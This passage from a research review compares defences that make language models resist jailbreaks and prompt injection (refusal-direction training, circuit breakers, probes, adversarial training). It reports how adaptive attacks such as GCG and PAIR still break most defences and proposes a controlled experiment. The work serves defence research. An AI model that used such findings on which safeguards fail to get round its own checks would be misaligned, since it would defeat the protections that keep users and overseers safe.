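Both comparisons come from teams with a competing method, and Schwinn worked on both DAT and the earlier attack on circuit breakers. The comparisons also mostly test unfamiliar attacks, not adaptive ones. Larger adaptive evaluations suggest that defences remain breakable. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) achieved success rates above 90% against twelve published defences. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that three recent Anthropic models resisted most attacks, but that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes.

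Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, have similar problems. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against these defences on one Qwen model averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Here too, adversarial training was brittle when its examples covered too few attack strategies.

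### How much credit interpretability deserves

ReFAT most plausibly benefited from interpretability, since its training removes a direction that researchers had already found and tested. Comparing it with refusal training on the same data shows that removing the direction helps, particularly against GCG. The comparison doesn't show that the refusal direction is necessary, because training with some other disturbance might have helped as well. CAT nearly matched ReFAT against GCG without using any particular direction.

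ReFAT did better than CAT against PAIR, mostly because of a large difference on Mistral. But Yu and colleagues tried several settings for ReFAT and used the default settings for CAT. When Chen and colleagues retested ReFAT and targeted LAT, the two scored within about one point of each other on all four attacks in the table. Training with the refusal direction thus seems to protect a model about as well as training with a gradient search, using a fraction of the computation and perhaps causing fewer needless refusals.

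Circuit breakers have a looser connection to interpretability. Zou and colleagues chose which activations to disrupt by collecting harmful text, not by identifying a circuit as the name suggests. Training also worked when the target was a new random positive vector at each step. A small probe trained on the same text achieved much of the benefit by stopping the answer when it detected harm. On Llama 3, the probe cut average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1% at about the same rate of needless refusals. However, no one had attacked the probe directly.

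Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, varying only the disturbance applied during training. Training with no disturbance gave the least robust model, and training with one targeted direction helped somewhat. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked much better, and matched training with all 512 that the search had produced. Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of directions matters more than their number. To establish this, they would also need to train with 64 similar directions, and with 64 random ones of the same size.

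To test how much interpretability contributes to this training, researchers could train four copies of one model on the same data, with disturbances of equal size. During training, they would remove the refusal direction from the first copy, a random direction from the second, and a direction that affects something unrelated, such as the language of the answer, from the third. They would train the fourth with disturbances found by gradient search. They would then adjust all four to refuse harmless requests equally often, because a model can look robust just by refusing more. Finally, a separate team would attack each copy with the same budget and full knowledge of its training.

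If the refusal direction did no better than the random or unrelated direction, the gain would come from adversarial training in general. If it beat those two but only matched the gradient search, interpretability would have reduced the compute needed for training without making the model safer. Interpretability would have improved the protection itself only if the refusal direction also beat the gradient search. In that case, the gain should be largest against attacks that strongly suppress the refusal direction in the original model, and small against attacks that succeed while leaving it active.
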